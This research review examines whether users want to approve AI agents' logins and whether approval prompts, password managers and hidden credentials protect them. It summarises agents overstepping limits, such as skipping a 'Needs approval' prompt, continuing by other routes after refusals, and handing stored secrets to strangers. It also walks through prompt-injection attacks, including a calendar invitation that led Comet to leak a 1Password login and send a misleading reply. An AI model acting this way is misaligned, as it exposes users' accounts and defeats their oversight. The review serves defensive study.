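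The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Wheeler and colleagues estimated how the answers varied with each of several factors, holding the others constant. An extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.47-point higher preference for automation. An extra point of concern about privacy was associated with almost no difference (0.003 points, 95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043).

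People who worry about their data may still be less willing to use an agent, because the worry can make them trust it less. Suppose the account holder fears that an agent will leak her details, so she distrusts it and compares the tariffs herself. Her privacy concern has changed her decision, but the model compares her with people who trust agents equally little, so the effect appears as an effect of trust. The researchers claim only that privacy concern didn't explain any further variation once they had taken trust and the other factors into account.

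The survey also can't settle the question about logins, because none of its questions mentions a login or a password. The two privacy questions cover companies sharing personal data with third parties and the AI learning or inferring sensitive details about the user. Someone could worry a lot about advertising profiles and very little about a stolen password, or the reverse.

Some of the tasks, such as bringing together information from bank accounts and investments or cancelling unused subscriptions, would probably need a login. But the descriptions don't say how the agent would sign in, so some respondents may have imagined handing over a password and others an official connection set up by the bank. On average, fewer than 60 people answered about each task, which is too few to say much about any one of them.

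People who wanted little or no automation could choose reasons from a list. The reason closest to a concern about logins was "I would not feel comfortable sharing the required information." For a banking task, that information might be a password, an account balance or a list of purchases. A survey could separate concern about passwords from the rest by offering the option "I would not want the AI to have my password."

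People disagreed about how much an AI should do with their personal finances, which the average privacy rating doesn't show. Finance tied with mental health for the highest privacy concern, at 3.32 out of 5. Yet in 17.0% of answers about finance, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, the third-highest share of the nine areas. In 18.7%, they wanted it to do none of the task, the second-highest share. A product that always makes users take over would annoy the first group, and one that signs in without asking would alarm the second.

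Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe, in their own words, how the AI should do the task. In 48.0% of the usable answers, people asked the AI to do the work or take an action for them. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what it did. One of these people wanted an agent to arrange an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

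That 8.8% looks low beside the students' strong agreement that they wanted to approve important actions. The question format probably explains much of the difference. It's easy to agree with a statement about approving "important actions", but people filling in an empty text box write only what comes to mind. The students had also just watched an agent send an email without asking. The agreement score may overstate how much people think about approval in advance, and the text box answers probably understate how much they would mind not having it.

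The order of questions can also affect the answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a study of how people decide what data an agent may use, deliberately began with questions about privacy, and cites earlier work showing that this makes people more cautious. Wheeler's survey put the privacy questions at the end of each scenario. But everyone answered the same questions nine times, so after the first scenario they knew that privacy would come up.

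General opinion polls are even less direct evidence about logins. Wheeler's team cites a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-profit that doesn't sell AI or password managers. Half of US adults felt more worried than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted a greater say in how it affects them. Respondents may have been thinking of job applications, medical decisions or the news they see. We can't infer from a general wish for control over AI whether a person would rather type a password than approve its use.

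### The reasons people give

Some of users' reasons for wanting control of the login step concern the password, and others concern the account it opens, so a design that addresses one reason may not address another.

Theft is the worry most directly connected to the login. In the Chinese interviews, people feared that an agent could extract a password as they signed in. Few users seem to have seen anything like this happen. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to each judge five of 23 types of agent failure. Of the 14 who considered an agent exposing private information, only one had experienced it.

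That is weak evidence of safety, though it may be reassuring, because a user may never learn that a password has appeared in a log. The same participants tended to think that the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice.

Complaints about unwanted actions are easier to find. Mittal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing their users. The agent had done work outside the task in 498 of these and had taken a serious step without asking in 276. Only 81 were complaints about an agent asking when it should have carried on.

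On these figures, people complain more than three times as often about an agent that doesn't ask as about one that asks too much. But many of the posts came from forums for programmers, whose agents might delete files or rewrite code, and few people bother to post about a minor interruption. The researchers also found that the number of posts about a failure was unrelated to how many of their 73 participants had experienced it, so the posts show that unwanted actions bother people but not how often they happen.

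An unwanted action is worse when it can't be undone. The students' reaction to the email is the best evidence for this, though it's unclear whether they minded more that they couldn't undo it or that a professor would see it. In an online account, an action can have one of these problems without the other. For example, deleting old bills may be permanent even though nobody else sees it, and a user may be able to easily cancel a change of tariff that the supplier has seen.

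Accountability is a good reason to want control, but these studies contain little about it. An email to a professor goes out under the student's name, which may be part of why the students wanted to read it first. Wheeler's questionnaire has no question about who should pay if an agent makes a mistake. A bank customer who shares her password may have to bear the loss when an agent pays too much (see the section on banks). People rarely mention accountability, but they might care about it and want more control if they knew this.

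Some reluctance comes from not understanding the request. Several of the Chinese participants, despite their experience, didn't know what data their agents collected or where it went. One said there might be documentation but that they would never read it. The people who thought Operator was asking them to make the slides had misunderstood its request.

A clearer message might remove this kind of objection. At the utility's login page, the agent could explain that it needs to read the current tariff, and that the user only has to sign in and it will finish the comparison by itself. If she still refuses, that is better evidence that she wants to keep the agent out of her account.

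### What people do with their passwords

Banks have found agents inside customers' accounts, generally because the customers had handed over their logins. The reports don't include how many customers did this or how many refused, so the people who share passwords may not be the ones who tell researchers they're worried. The reports may therefore be compatible with a widespread wish to control the login, even though the two seem to conflict.

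A person could also dislike giving an agent her bank password and still do it without being inconsistent. She might see no other way to get her bills paid, because the bank doesn't offer agents a safer kind of access. Her choice would show that she preferred sharing the password to having no help, but not that she preferred it to approving each login, since nobody gave her that option.

Effort also matters, because a stopped task is an immediate problem, while a leak is only a possible future one. Wang argued for 1Password that people paste in a password to keep the agent moving. The studies of agents in use confirm that login requests interrupt people at unwelcome moments, but none of them measures how many people respond by pasting in a password.

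The closest figures on behaviour come from a survey of chatbot users conducted before Operator's release. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week in the summer of 2024. Of the 601 who used chatbots at work, more than 92% said they had never entered a password into one at work, and the same was true of bank account and passport numbers.

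Most people had no reason to give a chatbot a password in 2024, because it usually couldn't log in to anything, so the low figures aren't good evidence of restraint. They also depend on people remembering what they typed and being willing to admit it. Still, the survey shows that a small minority shared such details even when they had little to gain.

People were more willing to connect a chatbot to their other software. Of those who used chatbots at work, 23.6% had given one access to another program, often their calendar or email, compared with 15.6% of those who used chatbots in their free time. An email account can expose far more private information than a single password, and services often use email to reset passwords. Many people may see a connection button as routine and a request for a password as a warning sign, even when the connection gives away more.

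Grosse and Ebert also tested whether people's concern about security and privacy predicted their behavior. At work, concern helped predict who regularly removed sensitive details from their messages, but not who connected the chatbot to other programs. The only predictor of connecting it was whether the employer allowed chatbots at all. If the same pattern holds for agents, the options that companies and employers offer could affect how people log in more than their own concerns do.

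### An experiment that could separate the reasons

A person who won't let an agent into her utility account may be protecting her password, or she may not want an agent to do the job at all. The existing studies can't show which reason applies, because none of them changes only the way the agent logs in.

*It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) randomly assigned participants to read that either an AI agent or a human would share information on someone's behalf. Participants then said whether each of nine ways of sharing it was acceptable. Because the assignment was random, comparing the two groups' answers shows how much it mattered that the helper was an AI.

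An experiment on logins could describe the tariff comparison in the same way to everyone and randomly vary whether the helper is an AI agent or a human assistant, and whether the helper receives the password or signs in through a password manager without seeing it. In every version, the helper would be able to do the same things in the same account for the same hour. In two more groups, the AI agent or the human would get a downloaded file of the household's electricity use instead of logging in.

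| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People accept the AI less than the human by about the same margin in every version, even with the file | General distrust of agents |
| Sharing the password lowers acceptance of both helpers equally | Reluctance to share a password with anyone |
| Sharing the password lowers acceptance of the AI much more | A specific worry about agents handling passwords |
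| People accept the AI with the file but not in the account, even when it can't see the password | Worry about what the agent could see or do after login |

Suppose 80% of people accept the human assistant when the password is hidden and 60% when the assistant receives it, so sharing the password lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points. If acceptance of the AI agent falls from 70% to 50%, the drop is the same, and the 10-point gap between the human and the agent reflects distrust of the agent. If it falls from 70% to 30%, the drop is 40 points, and the extra 20 come from a worry about giving passwords to agents in particular.

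The experiment would need about 700 people in each of the four main groups, or 2,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra drop of 10 percentage points, assuming acceptance is around 60% to 70%. That is many more people than the studies of agents in use have had. Each person should see only one version, and the questions about privacy should come last.

A further variation could deal with unwanted actions. Some participants would read that the helper can only view the account, and others that it can also switch the tariff. Half of the second group would also learn that they could cancel a switch within two weeks. Pochampally and colleagues call for a similar test that separately varies whether an action can be undone and whether other people see it. The researchers running this study could also give a random half of the participants a plain explanation of who sees the password,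 to find out how much reluctance comes from misunderstanding.

A second stage could examine what people do when a login page is holding up a task they care about, which answers about an imaginary agent wouldn't show. Volunteers would start a real task with an agent and, at the login page, choose whether to type the password themselves, approve its use or give it to the agent. The software would record the choice and stop before anyone entered a password, to avoid putting the account at risk.

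## Whether a person's approval makes a login safer

Users who want to approve every login may not be good at spotting the bad ones. Supporters of approval expect users to catch what software misses, such as a fake page or a login unrelated to the task. OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90% fits this view, but a confirmation only helps if the user reads it.

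Sceptics reply that people approve by habit, so asking them more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper about coding agents, compares a safeguard that asks the user five times with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth routine request, the user is tired and used to clicking "Approve", so she lets through a malicious action that she would have caught among only five requests.

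The experiments on this question cover emails, shopping, forms and files. None of them tests a takeover or a password manager's prompt, so their figures don't show how many bad logins people would stop.

### How often people notice a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online and gave each three tasks to do with an agent. They rigged every task so that the agent would mislead its user. In one, a malicious email made the agent leak information in a reply and then delete the evidence. In another, the agent inflated one travel company's price to steer the user towards a competitor.

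Participants saw one of three warnings: a message at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that stopped the task when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. People noticed 8.6% of the time with the opening message, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. The share who could say what had gone wrong was lower, at 2.7% with the opening message and 17.2% with the alert.

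Most of these people used AI every day or often, and about three-quarters had felt confident beforehand that they could spot problems with it. The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. A real product might not be able to do this, because its software would first have to recognise the problem. Even with the alert, most people didn't notice anything wrong.

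Interrupting people helped most when they could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, 9.8% of people spotted a problem when shown the notice, and 50% did when shown the alert. In the email task, which took more checking, the figures were 9.3% and 15%. At a login page, a user can quickly compare two addresses if the prompt puts them side by side. It is harder to work out whether the agent had a good reason to open that page.

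People who had missed the deception often trusted the system more after seeing a reminder or an alert, because they took the warning as a sign of good security. A login prompt that shows a notice about its phishing check could reassure users in the same way.

### People and agents on the same pages

The approval view also assumes that the user is harder to fool than the agent. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 people and six agents on the same 234 web pages, each altered to trick its visitor. The people worked by themselves, using invented personal details that they were told to protect as if they were their own.

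One trick hid a demand for unrelated sensitive data in a privacy policy. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy and about 90% entered the data. The test most like a fake login page used a link to a phishing site, where 38% of people entered private information. Two of the agents did so just as often, and Operator never did. But Operator completed only about a quarter of the tasks on those pages, while the people completed all of them, so it may have been safer partly because it made less progress on the tasks.

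Despite these results, a person can still be useful as a second check. If the agent and the user each fell for 38% of phishing pages and their mistakes were unrelated, about 15% of the pages would fool both. In practice the share is probably higher, because a convincing page can fool both of them, and the user may approve the login because she assumes the agent has already checked it.

People and agents also had different weaknesses. Emotional appeals to buy a subscription persuaded 69% of the people and almost none of the agents. Most agents nearly always left an unwanted subscription switched on when the page had preselected it. People did better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives their failure rate as 77% in a table and 36% in the text.

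### Watching an agent narrows attention

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising an agent. They asked 22 participants to do eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator. Each website contained one of 16 manipulative designs. Participants could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it play, or skip the task if they disagreed.

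People generally did better when they supervised Operator than when they worked alone. They avoided a harmful pre-selected option 80% of the time when supervising, compared with 33% alone. For a confusingly worded question, the rates were 82% and 45%. The paper reports that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines.

The good result was partly due to Operator, which had handled many of the designs well in an earlier test without a supervisor. People also tended to end a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't recognised the trick. Stopping like this is a reasonable way to stay safe at a login page, but it also means abandoning some harmless tasks.

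Supervision didn't help in the case closest to a login, where a shopping or social media site misled visitors into thinking they had to create an account. People avoided this 40% of the time alone and 25% when supervising an agent. With so few participants, the drop could be chance. But the low rates fit the interviews, in which people said they saw registration as normal because other sites had required it. They may see an agent's login request as equally normal.

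People noticed fewer manipulative designs while supervising the agent. Several looked only at the item it had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, which often made them miss actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

A user who gets a login prompt may have seen only the pages the agent chose. If the agent followed a bad link three steps earlier while looking for a utility company's website, the user may not know there was a better way to reach it.

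### How approval becomes a habit

Programmers have more experience of approval prompts than most people, because coding agents show them before running commands or changing files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Just under half of the 107 participants said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit this. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

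But they didn't treat all requests alike. About 77% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Several interviewees refused to give agents any passwords or other credentials. A login request might therefore get more attention than a request to open a file, at least from people who rarely see login requests.

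Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they approve without reading, because most of the requests may be harmless. To find out, someone has to test users with some requests they ought to refuse.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or deny each action allowed about 40% of these.

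Yan's participants stopped most of the unwanted actions, a much higher share than Li's participants detected in *Are You Sure?*. The tasks were different, but the way the researchers asked probably mattered too. Yan's prompts described a specific action and required a decision, whereas Li's participants mostly had to notice problems themselves. On this evidence, a prompt that names the site and asks for a yes or no should work better than a general warning to be careful.

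Some users switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts didn't explain what the user was approving, such as a short command that ran a script with unknown contents.

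These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how risky it is to switch prompts off. Programmers also see far more prompts than someone whose agent logs in to a utility account once a year. She won't tire of that one prompt, but she may click through it out of habit, as she does with cookie banners and other pop-ups.

### A thousand login requests

How much a user's approval protects her depends on which login requests reach her. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests over several years, and two of them are deceptive. If the user sees every request and catches half of the deceptive ones, on average she stops one and approves the other.

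Now suppose software approves the routine requests and shows her only 50 unusual ones. She reads these more carefully because there are fewer of them, and she catches 80% of the deceptive ones that reach her.

| How the product asks | Requests she sees | Deceptive requests she sees | Deceptive logins that go through, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1,000 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Only unusual requests; software flags both deceptive ones | 50 | 2 | 0.4 |
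| Only unusual requests; software misses one deceptive one | 50 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Asking her less often makes her safer only if the software picks the right requests to ask about. With these numbers, it has to flag more than 62.5% of the deceptive ones to be safer than asking every time. If it flagged only half, asking less often would be no safer, even if she never made a mistake.

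Asking less often also saves time. If each decision took 33 seconds, 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours, and 50 would take less than half an hour.

A user may not read requests more carefully when she sees fewer of them. In Yan's experiment, a second group set rules in advance for whether the system should allow, ask about, or never carry out actions that spent money, sent information, deleted things or read private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went through, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

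Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, the rules let 15 run automatically and people approved the other 133 when asked. They approved about two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous ones, but the experiment can't confirm this because the two groups' systems differed in several ways. It does show that fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers.

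### What a login prompt should show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what information helps people decide whether to approve an agent's request in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw invoices.

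Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
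| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the last step, from the log to the sentence on the combined effect, is less certain. After adjustment, results were 7.9 percentage points better with the sentence, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also took about twice as long with the fullest prompts as with the short description, and found them more demanding.

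Better prompts also made people refuse harmless requests more often. With the last prompt, they refused 14% of them. At that rate, a user would turn down about 140 of the 998 genuine logins in the hypothetical example. The real number would probably be lower, because half the requests in the experiment were harmful, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's instruction, giving the exact action, stating its combined effect and letting her check the evidence. For the utility errand, a login prompt could follow that advice like this:

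| Part of the prompt | What the account holder would see | Where the information should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | "Sign in to your utility account and compare plans" | The original message, word for word |
| The login | The site's full address, the saved address and her username | The browser and the password manager |
| How the agent got there | "The agent followed a link from a tariff comparison site" | The browser's record of pages visited |
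| The effect | "The agent will be able to read your bills and switch your plan until you log out" | The product's and the utility's settings |

The last column matters because a deceived agent can unknowingly give a false explanation. Hossain and colleagues ignore the agent's explanation and take the facts from a separate program that records what the agent does. 1Password's prompt for Claude, by contrast, can include a reason that the agent wrote.

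The prompt shouldn't describe the login as safe if the software has only checked the address. It should also show when information is missing. For example, if the browser can't determine how the agent reached the page, the account holder may want to open the utility's website herself. If the address or the account changes after she approves, the software should request her approval again.

A clear summary can still leave out something important. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and the same number with the summary. In a separate test, the software behind the summaries detected 89% of 120 violations, so about one in ten would not have appeared in a prompt.

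### When the prompt should appear

It is best to ask a user to approve a login when she knows something the software doesn't. For example, she knows whether she wanted the agent to open her email while it compared tariffs. She needn't approve a login just to confirm that the web address matches, because a password manager can compare addresses more reliably than a person can.

A product should ask the user to approve a login the first time an agent tries to use an account, when the account doesn't fit the task, or when the agent has reached the login page through a link from a stranger. If the session expires ten minutes later and the agent returns to the same address for the same task, another prompt adds little protection and may even teach the user to click without reading.

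Switching the tariff should need its own approval, even if she has already approved the login. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. At the login page she may not know which tariff the agent will find, so she can't sensibly agree to a switch. She can judge it later, when the prompt can show the new price, contract length and any cancellation period.

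The prompt also needs to give the user a clear way to refuse. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. An agent that can't use a saved password might try "Sign in with Google" or request a password reset instead.

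Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach. At the utility's login page, a "not on this page" button could let the agent look for the correct login page, while a "finish without signing in" button could limit it to published tariffs.

### Whether the product respects the answer

A user's careful answer to a permission request doesn't help if the agent can act without asking. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial products in May and June 2026. The products tended either to ask often or to let a language model decide, with little explanation.

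| Product | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| Claude | Sometimes skipped the prompt for an action set to "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Kept a folder permission in old sessions, with no way to withdraw it in the app |
| ChatGPT chat mode | Asked about every action that needed permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Had no permission settings for its remote browser |
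| Codex | Had an optional automatic reviewer that, once on, covered every tool in the session |

The Claude result matters most for logins. The researchers set email draft creation to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. The action was marked in a technical log as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

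A draft does little harm, and Anthropic may have changed this since. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably expects a prompt each time, so she may stop watching the agent. If a login setting worked the same way, she wouldn't know she had missed a chance to decide.

A password manager that withholds the password until the user approves, or a utility's server that checks a token's scope, avoids this problem because the agent can't make the decision for her.

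### The case for automating routine approvals

If people get tired of prompts, software could learn their preferences and answer the easy prompts for them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested this idea by asking just over 200 US adults which personal data an agent could share. Many answered consistently within one area of life, and their choices often resembled other people's, which made their answers easier to predict.

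The researchers' model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, or 94.4% when it made only confident predictions. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier choices. Examples from one to four earlier tasks raised this by 10.8 percentage points, so a product using such a model would learn a new user's preferences fairly quickly. It could approve predictable requests and ask the user about the rest.

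The model's main weakness is that it predicts what the user would approve, which may not be safe. The researchers sometimes had the agent request data it didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A model trained on those answers would learn to repeat the mistake. Writing about fatigue, Salerno and colleagues argue that someone who clicks "Allow" 50 times may be in a hurry, so a product shouldn't treat those clicks as a lasting preference.

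High accuracy on ordinary requests is also weak evidence that software will catch rare deceptive ones. In the hypothetical example, software that approved all 1,000 logins would be right 99.8% of the time and would let in both attackers. Developers need to test their software separately on deceptive requests and count how many it sends to the user.

Fixed rules are easier to check than predictions. A product could approve a login automatically if the user had approved the same account for the same recurring task, the address matched, and the agent could only read data. The product would ask the user again if the address was new or the agent requested to change something.

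Users may not write such rules themselves. When Yan's participants could decide in advance, they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. A product could instead offer a narrow rule after the first successful login, such as letting the agent read one utility account once a month for the next year.

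## Whether hiding the password from the agent is enough

OpenAI's sign-in form and 1Password's autofill hide the password from the model, so the agent can't type it into a fake login page or repeat it to a stranger. But a stranger doesn't need the password if the agent signs in to the right account and then follows the stranger's instructions there.

Most experiments on the first danger gave agents direct access to passwords or other secrets. Their results show how much hiding those secrets could help.

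### How often agents give passwords away

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models invented account details for 15 fictional services, including banks, shops and government offices. In one test, the user sent the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In another, the user only asked it to sort an inbox, where one message contained a request to do something in an account. Half the links in each test were genuine, and the researchers recorded what the agents submitted.

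| Model | Told to sign in: leaked details | Told to sign in: genuine logins not attempted | Sorting an inbox: leaked details | Sorting an inbox: genuine requests not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
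| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked details in both tests. The agents leaked less while sorting an inbox, but they also ignored many genuine requests. Ahmed and colleagues count ignoring these requests as a failure, which seems harsh because nobody had asked the agents to sign in anywhere, and many users would want an agent to leave such a message for them to handle.

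The leak rates also depend heavily on one kind of unsafe page, which had the correct address but no encryption, so someone on the network could read the password. When told to sign in, Sonnet 5 submitted login details on 87.5% of these pages. If these pages were excluded, its overall leak rate would be about 10% instead of 19.9%, and Opus 4.8's would be about 23%.

Telling the agents to act safely and use good judgement made little difference. Giving them the service's official address and telling them to compare it with the page's address helped much more. GPT-5.6-luna leaked details in 83.3% of the phishing cases with no help, and in 20.3% with the address and the instruction. Leaks fell for all seven models, and five of them also attempted more of the genuine logins. A password manager makes the same comparison without relying on the model.

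Users could also reduce leaks by asking the agent to check the site first, but most models then attempted fewer genuine logins. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but it went from attempting every genuine login to skipping 46.9% of them.

### Whether a cautious agent still finishes the job

An agent that spots a fake page may still have a real task to do. Suppose a user has an unpaid electricity bill and receives a fake email about it. A capable agent would ignore the link in the email, find the utility's real website and sign in there.

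Ahmed and colleagues tested this in 672 cases where the agent could find the correct address, either in the saved account details or in an earlier email. Depending on the model, the agent signed in at the right address without leaking anything in 0% to 27.7% of cases. GPT-5-mini did best, but it leaked details in another 10.4% of cases, and in the remaining 61.9% it neither signed in correctly nor leaked anything.

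In these cases, Opus 4.8 never leaked anything and never reached the real site. It referred the problem to the user in 722 of the full set of 768 cases, which is reasonable if she is there to deal with it. Sonnet 5 more often ignored the message, which could leave her with an unpaid bill she doesn't know about.

### Logins that the task doesn't need

An attacker can also persuade an agent to log in when the task doesn't require it. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each that made logging in look necessary. They gave the agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information, along with some made-up personal details. The attack text was written without knowledge of the agent's task or model.

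The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the same agent software. On average, the agents followed the fake login link in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86%. When the researchers ran GPT-4o in three different agent designs, the attack's average success rate ranged from 68% to 89%.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a model better at completing tasks may also be better at completing a fake login. They report that safety instructions and checks on the agent's actions reduced leaks but didn't stop them. They measured only how far the attack got, so their results don't show whether the agents that resisted finished their original tasks. The models they tested are fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

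Before the agent starts the tariff task, the user could tell it whether it needs to log in, and where. If she has asked it to compare published tariffs, any request for her password should stop the task.

### Agents with access to stored secrets

In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested agents that could read the passwords saved in Chrome. An email led the agents to a fake Amazon login page at a different address. Across 288 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gave away the full login at least 96% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 40% of the time.

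These rates are much higher than those in *CredLeakBench*, but they may not apply to fake pages in general, because they come from a single fake page and the user had told the agent to follow the link. The agents also almost never warned the user about phishing, even when they withheld the password. This is just as worrying, because a user who doesn't know her password has leaked won't change it.

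GPT-5.4 also leaked the login much more often when several agents shared the work, in 69% of runs compared with 11% as a single agent. One agent opened the page and another held the passwords. The agent holding the passwords tended to trust the other agent's request without checking the page's address.

Okta, a company that sells identity and login products, tested OpenClaw agents with stored secrets. In *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), an agent had to complete an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It put its entire store of credentials in the email field, although nobody had asked for them. The agent's model was designed to work without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream products.

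Agents using Claude models were often more careful, but not always. In one test, Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had taken over the chat account the user controlled her agent from. The attacker got the agent to reveal a login token. In another test, an agent gave out the refresh token for a test Gmail account, then warned that the user should cancel it.

Kirk and Daly describe individual tests and give no failure rates. Their conclusion that companies like Okta are well placed to manage agents also serves Okta's business. But their argument for keeping secrets from agents, that they "can't expose secrets they were never given," holds regardless of who makes it.

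Hiding the password would have prevented most of the password leaks in these experiments, but it wouldn't protect other personal information the agent knows. In *CredLeakBench*, some fake sites followed the login with a page asking for identity or financial details, and agents filled that in too. An agent that has just read the account holder's bills could give a fake site her address and account number even if it had never seen her password.

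### How Comet got into a 1Password vault

An agent that is already signed in can be tricked into leaking a password. Researchers at Zenity Labs hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, Comet opened the user's 1Password vault on the web, revealed a saved login and sent it to the attacker.

In a second version, Comet changed the password for the 1Password account and sent the attacker the information needed to take it over. The user saw only a normal reply about the meeting. 1Password's browser extension was unlocked and signed Comet in automatically, so Comet didn't have to break 1Password's encryption or guess a password. In the setup tested, the extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours by default.

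| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | Zenity Labs reported the attack to Perplexity and 1Password |
| 24 November 2025 | 1Password concluded that the attack didn't reveal a vulnerability in its own product |
| 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a fix |
| 30 January 2026 | 1Password published an advisory and a new setting |
| 13 February 2026 | Perplexity introduced its security measures |
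| 3 March 2026 | Zenity announced the attack publicly |

A second factor on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from signing in to it, even with the new password. It wouldn't have stopped Comet from reading the vault, because the user had already signed in, so the attacker could still have received saved logins one after another.

### Fixes that users had to switch on

Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions and made Comet stricter about asking before sensitive actions. It also let users block the agent from chosen websites. Zenity Labs considers blocking sites the strongest of these measures because it works regardless of what the agent has read, and says it would have prevented the whole attack. But users had to add each sensitive site themselves.

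1Password let users turn off automatic sign-in to the web vault and require confirmation before the extension fills in a login. According to Zenity Labs, the two settings together would have made the attack impossible, but neither was on by default. 1Password's *Manage autofill confirmation prompts* likewise tells users to choose in the settings which items need confirmation.

In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) defend 1Password's design. They say that the attack didn't bypass the company's security controls, that a locked extension can't fill anything in, and that nobody can use the extension to export the whole vault at once. The last limit would slow a thief down, but one login may be enough if it is for the user's main email account.

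CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reported that Perplexity issued a fix in February 2026. The fix may stop this particular attack, but the underlying weakness remains if a differently worded instruction can still mislead the agent. 1Password has since added Agentic Mode, which keeps agents away from the extension's buttons.

Zenity (2026) sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from publicity about such attacks. But both companies changed their products in response to the report. The researchers demonstrated the attack with a vault item they had set up themselves, and their report doesn't mention any real victims.

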